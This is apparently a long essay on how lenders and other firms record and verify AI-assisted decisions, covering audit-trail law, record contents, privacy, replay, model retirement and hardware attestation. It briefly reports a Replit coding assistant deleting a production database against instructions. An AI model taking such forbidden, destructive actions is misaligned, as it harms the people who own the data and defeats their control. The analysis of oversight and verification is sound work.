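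US medicines regulation is close to the securities rule. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations applies to electronic records that other FDA rules require, such as drug batch records. Firms must use secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails, and changes may not obscure earlier entries. If a technician changes a purity result from 93% to 96%, the record must keep both figures. Firms must also validate that their systems can identify invalid or altered records. The underlying rule sets the retention period, which for batch records is usually at least one year after the drug's expiry date.

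Part 11 dates from 1997 and refers to "operator entries and actions", which suggests a person at a keyboard. It does not address an AI system that corrects a batch record by itself, though it would be sensible to log the correction in the same way. FDA guidance has also softened the rule in practice. In 2003 the agency said it intended to use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail provisions, while continuing to enforce the underlying drug rules. Its 2018 guidance recommends, but does not require, that a firm's own staff review audit trails of critical data before the firm approves a record. The FDA may inspect and copy the trail, but no disinterested person has to review it before the drug is sold.

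UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on certain roads while the driver stays ready to take over. Each car must have a data storage system that logs the date and time when the automation starts or stops, issues a takeover request to the driver, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. The log must also give the reason for each takeover request. The software version present at each event must be identifiable, which the securities and credit rules do not require. After a crash, an investigator can use the log to establish whether the car or the driver was in control.

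The log lists events but does not record what the car perceived, so it could show that the system began an emergency manoeuvre at 14:02:07 but not whether it should have begun two seconds earlier. The regulation requires protection against manipulation, such as anti-tampering design, but a manufacturer could comply without giving investigators a way to detect changes made despite that protection. Access to the log depends on national and regional law, so the regulation does not specify who can check it. The regulation applies only in countries that have adopted it, which do not include the United States. Within the EU, these vehicle rules matter more than the AI Act, since most of the Act does not apply directly to cars.

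### What the loan applicant can obtain

In the United States, a lender's main duties come from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender must normally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either give the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. Saying that she failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach the required score is not enough.

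If the lender offered reasons in March instead of giving them, the applicant is too late to ask for them eighteen months later. The records should still exist, because Regulation B requires the lender to keep them for 25 months after the notice. Under the official interpretation, a lender that enters items from an application into a computerised system, and decides only on those items, may keep the information it entered instead of the whole application. The applicant needs that information to find out whether the system misread her income.

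She would have more trouble with the rules behind the refusal. The lender must keep recorded information that it used to evaluate her application, but Regulation B doesn't name the policy version, model version or settings. Oddly, the requirement is more explicit for marketing, where a lender that selects people in advance for a credit offer must keep its list of selection criteria for 25 months. A similar explicit duty for refusals would have covered the 40% cap on debt repayments in the loan example.

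Regulation B does not require records to be tamper-evident, and it accepts copies from any accurate retrieval system. It does not entitle the applicant to see her file or provide a disinterested person to check her case. She may have to sue to see the evidence. She generally has five years to sue, but the lender may delete the records after 25 months unless it learns of an investigation or a lawsuit. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changes to Regulation B, including its test for indirect discrimination, but not to its rules on reasons for refusal or record retention.

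Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles an applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked the company that had carried out the assessment how it had reached that result.

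The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot satisfy the duty by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the loan case, the lender might say that the system would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $300 a month higher, and a checker who had the model could test that statement.

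An explanation of today's model would not meet the "actually applied" requirement if the lender had replaced the model since March. To answer properly, the lender therefore has to keep some record of the old procedure, but the GDPR doesn't specify one. Recital 64 advises against keeping personal data solely to answer possible requests, and the regulation requires firms to delete personal data they no longer need. The lender can reduce this tension by keeping the policy and the model, which need not contain the applicant's data, for longer than her file.

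The Court also ruled on trade secrets, which are central to many disputes about scoring systems. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that national law cannot refuse access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is involved, as an Austrian provision did.

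The GDPR comes closest of the rules in the table to requiring a disinterested checker. Data protection authorities must be independent, and they must handle complaints and investigate them to the extent appropriate. The trade-secret procedure lets someone with no stake in the outcome see material that the applicant cannot, but weighing secrecy against access does not test whether the explanation is true. The GDPR gives the authority the power to test the explanation but does not guarantee that it will do so in each case.

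American courts have ruled differently on whether software used against a defendant can stay secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a proprietary risk score at sentencing, even though the defendant could not see how the software weighed its factors. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence the source code of a DNA analysis program, under a protective order. These were criminal cases, so they do not settle what a lender must disclose in a civil one. ComplexDiscovery describes more recent civil orders that treat prompts, the instructions people give an AI system, as material a court can order disclosed. One of these orders, in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil Co.*, was on hold in August 2026 while a district judge reviewed it.

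Article 86 of the AI Act could also fill a gap in the GDPR right. Article 15(1)(h) is aimed at decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so a lender might avoid it by having an underwriter make the final decision. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held in *SCHUFA* that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 covers any decision based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes it. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical effect because the GDPR right overshadows it. That is plausible for fully automated refusals, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, but it is less convincing when an underwriter signed the refusal after reading the system's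 recommendation.

For ordinary consumer loans, newer credit law may matter more than either. Member states had to apply the rules of Directive (EU) 2023/2225 from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, and for a person to review the decision. The reviewer may work for the lender, so the review need not be independent.

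The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting firms refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Lenders could try to use such a rule against applicants who want evidence for a lawsuit. The AI amendments that became law in July 2026 did not change the GDPR.

### Standards and official advice

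Technical standards could fill in much of what Article 12 leaves open. The European draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, also covers transparency and human oversight. Following such a standard is voluntary, but once the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A draft creates no such presumption. The late arrival of standards was one reason the logging duties were postponed.

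The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 24970, is devoted to AI system logging and is further along. ComplexDiscovery reports that it entered its final draft ballot on 28 August 2026. Once published, it would not bind a lender unless a contract or a regulator required it. Publication also wouldn't automatically create the AI Act's presumption of conformity, which depends on European recognition.

Other drafts are more specific about tamper evidence. Zhao examines one from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, on how AI agents prove who they are and what they may do. The draft states that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". The capital letters signal a requirement for anyone who implements the draft, but it is unfinished and creates no legal duty. Its minimum fields also have a serious gap, because they include the action an agent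 requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A firm could satisfy the list with a tamper-evident record that its agent had asked to send a message, without showing who the intended recipient was.

According to Zhao, NIST's draft on documenting AI covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work. A lender's approval settings and spending limits are part of the system, so a lender could document its model fully under the draft without recording any of the constraints around it.

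The 2026 Singapore Consensus offers more general advice. In its companion report on AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list auditability as one of ten principles, alongside traceable identity, human oversight and others. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Consensus, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. The Consensus describes itself as a scientific consensus on research priorities, not a policy document, so employees' participation does not commit their companies to anything. Bengio and colleagues also report that some practices are much more mature than others, and that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects.

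The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US broker-dealers, gives advice much closer to daily practice. Its 2026 oversight report, published on 9 December 2025, has a new section on generative AI. In it, FINRA warns that AI agents may act beyond the authority a user meant to give them, and that their multi-step tasks can make outcomes hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used and when.

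FINRA's rules on supervision and record-keeping bind its members, but the oversight report creates no new requirements. Proposals for technical safeguards sometimes fail to make that difference clear. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) match the existing duties to a system their company designed, in which a checker can replay an agent's whole run and confirm that blocked actions had no effect. This might help a broker meet its duties, but FINRA does not require replay. Storing the model version with every trade a broker's agent proposes is good advice, but failing to do so does not by itself break Rule 17a-4.

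## What must the record of a decision contain?

Most of these rules leave the contents of a decision record largely to the firm. Brandes proposes a general test called *record sufficiency*. A record is sufficient if it is true and lets a reader do four things with nothing but the record and the material it refers to:

- explain why the decision came out as it did;
- bound the decision, which means working out what anyone may rely on it for;
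- re-derive the decision, or see which parts of it nobody can repeat;
- challenge it.

Bounding is the least familiar of these uses. A refusal shows only that one lender turned down one application under one policy. Another firm that sees "refused" may conclude that the applicant can't repay her debts, even though the lender never found that.

Brandes intends the test for decisions on open questions, such as those where the evidence conflicted or the rule called for judgement. If nothing was open, an event log is enough. The test also covers decisions made by a fixed rule if people can reasonably dispute the choice of rule or its exceptions. It can therefore cover a lender whose system only applies a formula, because applicants often dispute lending policies.

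### Ten questions about one refusal

Brandes derives ten questions from the four uses by a removal test. A question belongs on the list if, when a record answers only the other nine, the reader can no longer explain, bound, re-derive or challenge the decision. Without an answer to the last question, for instance, the applicant might understand her refusal perfectly and still not know where to send an objection. The test doesn't prove that ten questions are enough, and Brandes wrote them with an existing record format in mind.

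To see how the lender might answer them, suppose the applicant's form gave an income of $3,000 a month from two jobs, but she uploaded a payslip only for the job that paid $2,400.

| Question | Entry in the lender's record | Needed to |
|---|---|---|
| Who claimed what? | On 3 March the applicant asked for $9,000 over three years | explain, re-derive, challenge |
| Why was the matter open? | Her form gave an income of $3,000 a month, and her payslip showed $2,400 | explain, bound |
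| What material did the decision rest on? | The form, the payslip and a credit report dated 3 March; repayments of $1,050 a month, including the new loan | explain, re-derive, challenge |
| Who or what decided? | The automated system; no underwriter opened the file | explain, challenge |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Lending policy 7.2 caps repayments at 40% of documented income, and $1,050 is 43.75% of $2,400. The policy also requires a request for missing proof of income before a refusal. The system sent no request | explain, re-derive, challenge |
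| What was the outcome, and where and for how long does it hold? | Refused, for this application only; she may reapply at any time | all four |
| What does the outcome not establish? | That she cannot repay, or that she misstated her income | bound |
| What must stay true for the outcome to hold? | Her documented income is below $2,625, and the credit report is hers | bound, challenge |
| Can anyone re-derive it? | The calculation, yes; the AI model that read the payslip might read it differently a second time | re-derive |
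| Where can she challenge it, and on what grounds? | With the lending review desk, for wrong or missing figures or a misapplied policy; an underwriter new to the case will review it | challenge |

Someone who had never met the applicant could find the lender's mistake from this record. The policy required a request for the second payslip, and the system sent none. If the system had counted the full $3,000, her repayments would have come to 35% of her income, well under the cap. The record is sufficient even though the decision was wrong, because it only has to give a true account of that decision.

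The last entry would need more detail under the EU's new consumer credit rules. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, a consumer can also give the lender her view, and the lender must tell her of her right to human intervention.

The lender has to write all this in March, before any dispute begins. One of Brandes's automated checks therefore flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, but a lender could evade this check by entering a false time.

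### The constraints in force

By the time of the dispute, "lending policy 7.2" may be a name that nobody at the lender recognises. The lender therefore has to keep what the name refers to, along with everything else that governed the system in March:

- the full text of policy 7.2, the date it took effect, and the cap and proof rule it contains;
- the exact versions of the model that read the payslip and of the model that scored the application, with the suppliers' identifiers;
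- the written instructions that told the first model which figures to extract, such as monthly income before tax;
- thresholds and settings, such as a minimum credit score of 600;
- the system's permissions, here to refuse loans of up to $15,000 without an underwriter;
- the approvals for each of these, with names and dates.

The lender need only store each version of its policy once, because thousands of records can refer to it. If each record also contains a hash of the version, a checker can confirm that the archived policy is the one the system used, provided that the hash is genuine. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) includes fields for a hash of the active configuration, the result of the policy check, the level of authorisation and the final output after any override. If an underwriter had overruled the system, the lender would need to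 keep both the system's result and the underwriter's.

A system that works in several steps needs a record of each step. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that a firm can log a great deal and still not know which model step or tool call determined a disputed decision. In the loan case, the lender should record that the first model read $2,400, that the credit score passed, and that the cap then triggered the refusal. If the lender recorded only the inputs and the word "refused", nobody could tell whether the score or the cap caused the refusal.

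Firms can't assume that their software records these things by default. In *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, Solozobov (2026) examined how much of seven kinds of information a later reader could recover from sample traces. The traces came from six common toolkits and protocols for AI agents, including those of Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, and the agent's reasoning was the only gap that did not depend on the toolkit. Each toolkit had only one sample, written to demonstrate the software, and one person classified them all. The results are enough to show that the defaults differ, but not to rank the suppliers.

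Solozobov illustrates the problem with an incident from July 2025, when an AI coding assistant made by Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The deletion was easy to establish, but it may be much harder to find out who had authorised the assistant to act and under which policy.

*Brain API* (2026) compares its system's purpose-built decision record with an ordinary log of accepted and rejected requests, using six questions that an auditor might ask. The decision record contained the answers to all six, while the log contained the answers to only two. However, the system's designers devised the test themselves, and two of the questions were about alternatives that the ordinary system never receives, so its log could not have contained the answers.

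### What a program can test

A lender with a million records will want software to check them. Software can check what Brandes calls *conformance*, which means that the required fields are filled in and the dates and cross-references agree. Conformance concerns the form of the record, not whether the decision followed the lender's policy. *Adequacy* means that the answers are specific enough to use, and a reader has to judge that. If the entry on how to challenge a refusal is "contact the responsible department", it passes a test for empty fields but is of little use to the applicant. Sufficiency requires both adequacy and fidelity, whether or not the decision was a good one.

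Brandes used three invented records to test how well software could detect defects: a label in a dataset, the release of a photograph, and a change to a clinical trial's registered outcomes. A script made 164 variants, each with a single defect, and Brandes ran four checks on every variant. One was schema validation, which tests whether a file has the structure its format requires, and the other three tested the content in more detail.

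| Defect | Variants | Rejected by schema validation | Rejected by at least one of the four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required top-level property is missing | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| A field that answers one of the ten questions is empty | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| A field required for that type of decision is missing | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Two parts of the record contradict each other | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The 31% figure doesn't show how many bad records schema validation catches in general, because Brandes wrote the format, the records, the checks and the defects, and chose how many defects of each kind to include. Schema validation missed three of the groups because Brandes designed those defects to be valid under the schema. The perfect scores in the last column are also unsurprising, because Brandes planted the defects that each check was designed to find.

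Two other results are more informative because a single example is enough to establish each. When Brandes blanked everything in the records that the schema allowed to be blank, all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty, and the records were still valid. The five example records supplied with the format also passed all four checks, even though they were boilerplate. Their instructions for disputing a label were word for word the same as those for disputing a piece of software. A lender should therefore give little weight to a supplier's promise of "schema-valid decision records".

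Brandes didn't test the records on readers, so nobody knows yet whether a sufficient record helps people explain or challenge a decision better than an ordinary one does.

### What online platforms write

The EU already requires one kind of decision record. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must give users a *statement of reasons* when they restrict content or accounts. Platforms submit these statements to a public European Commission database, which listed more than 4.7 billion of them in November 2026.

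Brandes compared the 35 fields of the database format with the ten questions. The fields fully cover four: what material the decision rested on, who decided, under which rule, and with what outcome. They partly cover two more, who claimed what and what the outcome doesn't establish. No field covers why the matter was open, what the outcome depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it, or how to challenge it.

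The Act requires platforms to tell users how to challenge a decision in the statement they send them, so it matters less that the public database leaves this out. On its *API and Schema* page, the European Commission tells platforms not to submit any personal data, so the database could never hold the full decision records that the loan applicant needs.

Brandes then read 25 real statements, one from each of 25 platforms chosen in random order, almost all from 2 November 2026. All 25 identified which platform made the decision and gave the outcome. Only 7 fully explained why the item fell under the rule, and under a stricter reading only 1 did. That statement concerned a browser extension that asked for two permissions it didn't use. Only 2 statements touched on any of the four questions that the format has no field for. In one of them, the platform told a host that it could offer short-term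 stays again if it updated its registration.

A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, but no independent person repeated the work. The sample is too small to show how common good explanations are across billions of statements. Still, Brandes had predicted in writing that most statements would fully explain the rule, and the prediction was wrong. The European Commission allows 2,000 characters for that explanation and another 5,000 for the facts, so lack of space was not the obstacle.

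Platforms' heavy use of catch-all categories may come partly from a badly designed form. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compares the database's categories with platforms' own terms and conditions, and finds that the categories overlap and partly cover different subjects. The study can't show how much the form contributes, because it didn't examine enforcement and its automated classifier agreed only modestly with the one human annotator.

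A lender could easily make the mistake of recording only a reason chosen from a form. If the form offers both "income too low" and "debts too high", either fits a refusal made because repayments were 43.75% of income. The applicant would learn more from the calculation.

### Rehearsing the request

A lender can find out whether its records are usable by trying to use them before anyone complains. Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager, proposes doing this regularly in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in March 2026. In a *proof drill*, staff from several departments reconstruct one recent case within a set time, in a form that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end. Seventy-two hours is a possible starting point for some kinds of work, but the limit should depend on the risk. The file needs four kinds of record:

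- an audit trail, with the input, the output, any human edits and the action taken, all with times;
- the system in force, including the model version, instructions, key settings and approvals for important changes;
- the chain of reliance, meaning the inputs that shaped the outcome and where they came from;
- an accountability and learning record, which names the person responsible for review and covers the checks made and any later changes.

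The last of these goes beyond Brandes's ten questions, which concern the decision at the time the system made it. If the lender found in June that its system often failed to ask for missing payslips, the applicant would want to know.

A regulator could also ask for a drill during a routine examination. Bouzoukas would treat a failed drill as a weakness that somebody must fix before a retest, not as proof of wrongdoing. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where organisations hold exercises because a written plan may not work under pressure.

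Bouzoukas proposes the proof drill but reports no trial results. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a logging system for AI agents, comes closest to a test. The system's designers ran reconstruction drills, but they simulated the failures, wrote the queries themselves and compared their system only with plain logs. No one yet knows how a bank's staff would cope with a real case.

If the lender picks the case for a drill, it can pick an easy one, so the regulator should choose the case or draw it at random. At least some drills should use cases that are eighteen months old, because the loan dispute begins after that long and a recent case shows little about how the records age.

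### Fuller records and the applicant's privacy

The loan record contains the applicant's income, debts and employment, and the lender would have a similar record for everyone who applied. A thief, a curious employee or a marketing department could use those records in ways the applicants never agreed to.

Under the *data minimisation* principle in European data protection law, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, advises firms to identify the minimum they need and hold no more. A record too thin to settle a dispute can also breach the principle, because the data must be adequate. The lender needs the $2,400 figure and proof of where it came from, but probably not a full bank statement that also shows which pharmacy the applicant uses.

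Data protection rules also apply to logs. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that in 2022 Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation for logging too much information about people's requests to have their data deleted.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends three ways to make logs smaller:

1. Store a hash of each item and a note of where it was used, if the item itself exists elsewhere.
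2. Keep the full content only for cases that matter, including refusals and cases sent for review.
3. Delete the content early, but keep the structure of the log for as long as the law requires.

Storing hashes instead of personal data and deleting data early both make a decision harder to check. A hash of a payslip is useful only while somebody still has the payslip. A hash of the income figure alone protects very little, because anyone could hash every plausible income and look for a match. Early deletion is risky if people can complain about a decision years later.

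Keeping full content only for refusals would help this applicant but could defeat a discrimination claim, which may depend on comparing her with people the lender approved. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) notes a similar problem with a police face recognition system in Wales. Deleting the images of people the system had not recognised, to protect their privacy, made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

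*Controlled access* avoids some of these losses by restricting who can see the data instead of deleting it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes a single record from which each reader gets only the parts needed for their purpose. The applicant could see her figures and the rule, an examiner the whole file, and the model's supplier the technical steps without her name. Every version would carry the same identifier, so a later explanation can be traced to the original event.

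*Agent Flight Recorder* describes encrypting data that must eventually be deleted, then later destroying the key. This leaves the log's structure intact but makes the encrypted contents unreadable. Whether this counts as erasure under the GDPR is unsettled, partly because the unencrypted details may still identify someone.

Privacy is a weak reason for a lender to keep only the word "refused", because the applicant whose data the lender is protecting also needs that data. The lender can protect privacy by recording the right things and restricting who can see them.

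### Records written for self-protection

People who write records know that the records may be used against them. An underwriter who must tick "reviewed" on every refusal can tick it without opening the file, which leaves the lender with a false record instead of no record.

The best evidence on how staff respond to record-keeping comes from Chappidi and colleagues. They recruited 400 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and surveyed 100 who said they worked with or managed algorithmic systems. The 100 came from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less. Fifty-eight agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the change positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful with customers' details.

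Twenty-three respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One said some staff avoided it because they weren't skilled with the technology. Another described people who made mass changes to information to meet their performance targets, then reversed the changes after the audit.

Brandes summarises the survey as if several respondents had described colleagues falsifying records or adjusting their timing. Chappidi and colleagues write only that people may do these things, and their survey did not count how many did. The account of the reversed changes comes from a single report. The survey is good evidence that resistance occurs in many workplaces, but it can't show how often anyone falsifies a record, let alone how often lenders' staff do.

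Forty-seven per cent of the survey's respondents said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". If the lender uses the same record to settle disputes and to decide bonuses, its staff have a reason to make the record look good. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations limit how they use such records to monitor employees, and regularly check that the records describe the work accurately. That seems sensible, though nobody has tested whether it makes records more accurate.

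Automatic capture can help a checker judge the underwriter's tick. If the system logs that she had the file open for four seconds, the checker will give the tick little weight. But the same log would let her manager time everything she does, so the lender has to limit access to her data as well as the applicant's. Automatic capture also wouldn't stop someone from changing the entries before an audit and changing them back afterwards. To catch that, the checker needs a history of changes that the people making them can't edit.

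## Can a checker confirm that the stated model and rules produced the decision?

A decision record can list a model and a policy that the lender did not use. Suppose the record lists version 4 of a model as having processed an applicant's payslip in March, and policy 7.2 as the reason her application was refused. If an engineer had switched the system to a cheaper model the week before and forgotten to update the label, the record would look the same and its hash would still match.

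A lender that rents its model may not itself know which model made a decision. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that hosted services name the model they run but give no cryptographic evidence for the claim. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a supplier can profit by answering with a smaller, older or more heavily compressed model than the one it named, because it keeps the difference in cost. The checker therefore has reason to doubt both the lender and its supplier.

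To confirm that the stated model and rules produced the decision, a checker can replay the decision, rely on hardware that signs a statement of what it ran, or verify a mathematical proof.

### Replaying a fixed rule

*Replay* means running the recorded inputs through the same model or rules again to see whether they produce the same result. For the lender's 40% cap, this means repeating one division, which gives 43.75% on any computer in any year.

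*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) builds an approval system on this property. Before an AI agent may take a high-risk action, such as prescribing a controlled drug, separate outside sources must each sign a fact about the case. A fixed policy program then decides from the signed facts alone. Anyone with the log can later verify the signatures and run the policy again. The lender could copy this by having a payroll company sign the income figure and a credit bureau sign the debts. The checker would then not have to take the lender's word for her income of $2,400, though the payroll company could still be wrong.

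Even when a rule is fixed, a checker can replay it only if the record holds everything the rule used. A rule that looks up the current date or credit file may give a different answer next year. To replay policy 7.2, the checker also needs to know whether the system requested the missing payslip.

### Why a language model may not repeat itself

The model that read the payslip is harder to replay. A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every candidate for the next token. If the operator sets the model's *temperature* to zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring candidate, so identical inputs should give identical outputs.

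Rerunning a language model on the same input often doesn't reproduce its original output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that a large open model gave 80 different answers when it was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

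The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230. The same happens when it adds the second 4, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens have almost the same score, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then change too.

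The model's reading of the applicant's payslip could therefore depend on how busy the supplier's servers were that morning, which nobody recorded. A clearly printed "$2,400" would probably be read the same way regardless, but a smudged one might not be. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 188 requests in which a model had to choose a software function to call. Two of the calls changed when only the batch changed.

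Engineers can remove the variation by fixing the order of the additions. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 answers were identical. In its speed test on a smaller model, the best fixed version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. The price has since come down:

- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. It also lets the operator set a seed for each request, so that answers involving random choices can be replayed.
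- *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request for repeatable output could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, which may be why few commercial services offered it.
- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes repeatable software for a large model with "minimal performance overhead".
- Qi and colleagues protect only the requests that need it, and add 0.5–0.8% to the running time of ordinary batching.

At less than 1%, cost is no longer a good reason for a lender that runs its own model to skip this.

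However, software modes labelled "deterministic" do not always reproduce a model's results exactly. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. They varied the batch, the way the software split up the prompt, and its reuse of earlier computation, then compared the models' raw scores bit for bit. With one Llama model, three of the four configurations matched every time. With a Gemma model, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. The researchers' own program, which comes with a machine-checked proof of repeatability, passed all 5,488 comparisons but ran more slowly than the ordinary modes. Because repeatability varied by model, a lender should test replay on the model it uses.

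Repeatability also holds only for a fixed combination of hardware and software. Qi and colleagues got different texts from the same prompt on one type of Nvidia chip, even with a single request in the batch, until they switched off one standard component. To replay the decision exactly eighteen months later, the lender would need the same type of chip and the same software versions as in March.

If an exact replay is impossible, the checker can look for a near match. *DiFR* (2025) proposes that the supplier share its random seed, so that a checker can rerun a sample of requests on a trusted copy of the model and see whether the answers differ by more than rounding would explain. This is a good way to catch a supplier that has been substituting a cheaper model for months, because the differences accumulate, but it is weaker evidence about one loan application. The checker also needs a copy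 of the model. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that outside testing of a closed model can only compare the service with its own past answers to see whether it has changed.

Even a perfect replay does not prove that the stated model ran, because a much cheaper model would probably also have extracted "$2,400". This may not matter to the applicant, who mainly wants to know whether the system she was told about would have refused her. It matters more to a regulator that approved one model and suspects the lender of using another.

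### When the old model is gone

Suppliers regularly withdraw old models. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) examines how this affects later checks. The "evaluator" is the model that made the decision. Siddiqui had listed 22 model retirements at three providers. The median time from release to retirement was about 16 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years. The loan dispute begins eighteen months after the refusal, and the model may already have been several months old at the time of the refusal.

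The list is a sample, and different services can withdraw the same model at different times. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 from its own services on 19 February 2026, while Google Cloud scheduled a later shutdown. The EU rule that technical documentation be kept for ten years does not require anyone to keep the model itself running.

Ku and Siddiqui's data suggest that it is a mistake to rerun an old application on whichever model the supplier recommends as a replacement. Siddiqui gave 50 cases to four open models on Groq, a hosting service, and asked each model to approve or decline. He ran each case three times on each model at temperature zero, and the comparison used the model's most frequent answer.

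| Models compared | Relationship | Decisions that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B | Groq recommends the second as a replacement | 19 of 50 (38%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B | Groq recommends the second as a replacement | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | same family, different sizes | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B | same family, released together | 15 of 50 (30%) |

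Variation between runs can't explain these differences, because within each family only 2 of 100 combinations of model and case gave different decisions across the three runs.

The 38% figure is the most relevant. The smallest Llama model approved 49 of the 50 cases, so almost any stricter model would have disagreed with it often. But Ku made the 38% comparison afterwards, using answers collected for another purpose. The GPT-OSS models could write longer answers and had a reasoning setting that the Llama models lacked, which may explain part of the gap. With only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 52%. These results don't show how often a new model would reverse a real lender's decisions, but they are reason enough not to assume that a replacement behaves like the original.

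In the 38% comparison, 18 of the 19 changes were from approval to refusal. If the lender tested the applicant's file on a stricter replacement and got another refusal, it might wrongly conclude that the old system had been right.

A lender can avoid the problem by using an open model and keeping a copy, or by requiring its supplier to preserve the old one. Otherwise it has to run its tests while the model is still available. In March, for example, it could submit the application again with an income of $3,000 and store the answer. Ku and Siddiqui recommend choosing such tests in advance and keeping every raw response. They also show that a few repeats aren't enough. If a model gives the same answer 30 times in a row, the 95% interval for how often it would answer differently still extends to about 11%. Getting that limit below 2.4% takes 157 identical answers from independent runs.

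No lender can anticipate every question. If an applicant later asks what would have happened with a smaller loan, and nobody tested that while the model existed, the lender can no longer find out.

### Hardware that signs for what it ran

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer that is designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. It can also sign a statement about the software it loaded, which is called an *attestation*. In outline, this works as follows:

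1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the lender loads its program, the chip computes a hash of the program.
3. The chip signs that hash together with a short piece of data, which the lender can use for a hash of the decision record.
4. The lender stores the signature with the record.
5. The checker verifies the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the program's hash with the expected one.

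If the chip's signature covers only the program that runs models, the lender could load any model into that program. The program therefore has to hash the model file, the policy, the inputs and the outcome, and include the hashes in the record that the chip signs. The checker also has to know what the program does, because a hash identifies a program but doesn't show that it works correctly.

The attestation doesn't show whether the payslip was forged, or whether the lender processed the application twice and kept the attestation for the result it preferred. The checker must also trust the chip's manufacturer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what that trust includes: the manufacturer's master keys, the chip's built-in software, and its resistance to *side channels*, such as timing, that leak secrets. If researchers find a flaw in the chip next year, the checker will have to ask whether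 the lender could have exploited it in March.

Microsoft has rented out protected machines with Nvidia H100 chips through its Azure cloud service since 2024, so a lender that runs an open model itself can obtain attestations. A lender that uses a closed model depends on its supplier for them, and *Ventor-QTest* describes ordinary model services as returning only text and details that the supplier controls. According to Song, attestation also ties the lender to particular chips and doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

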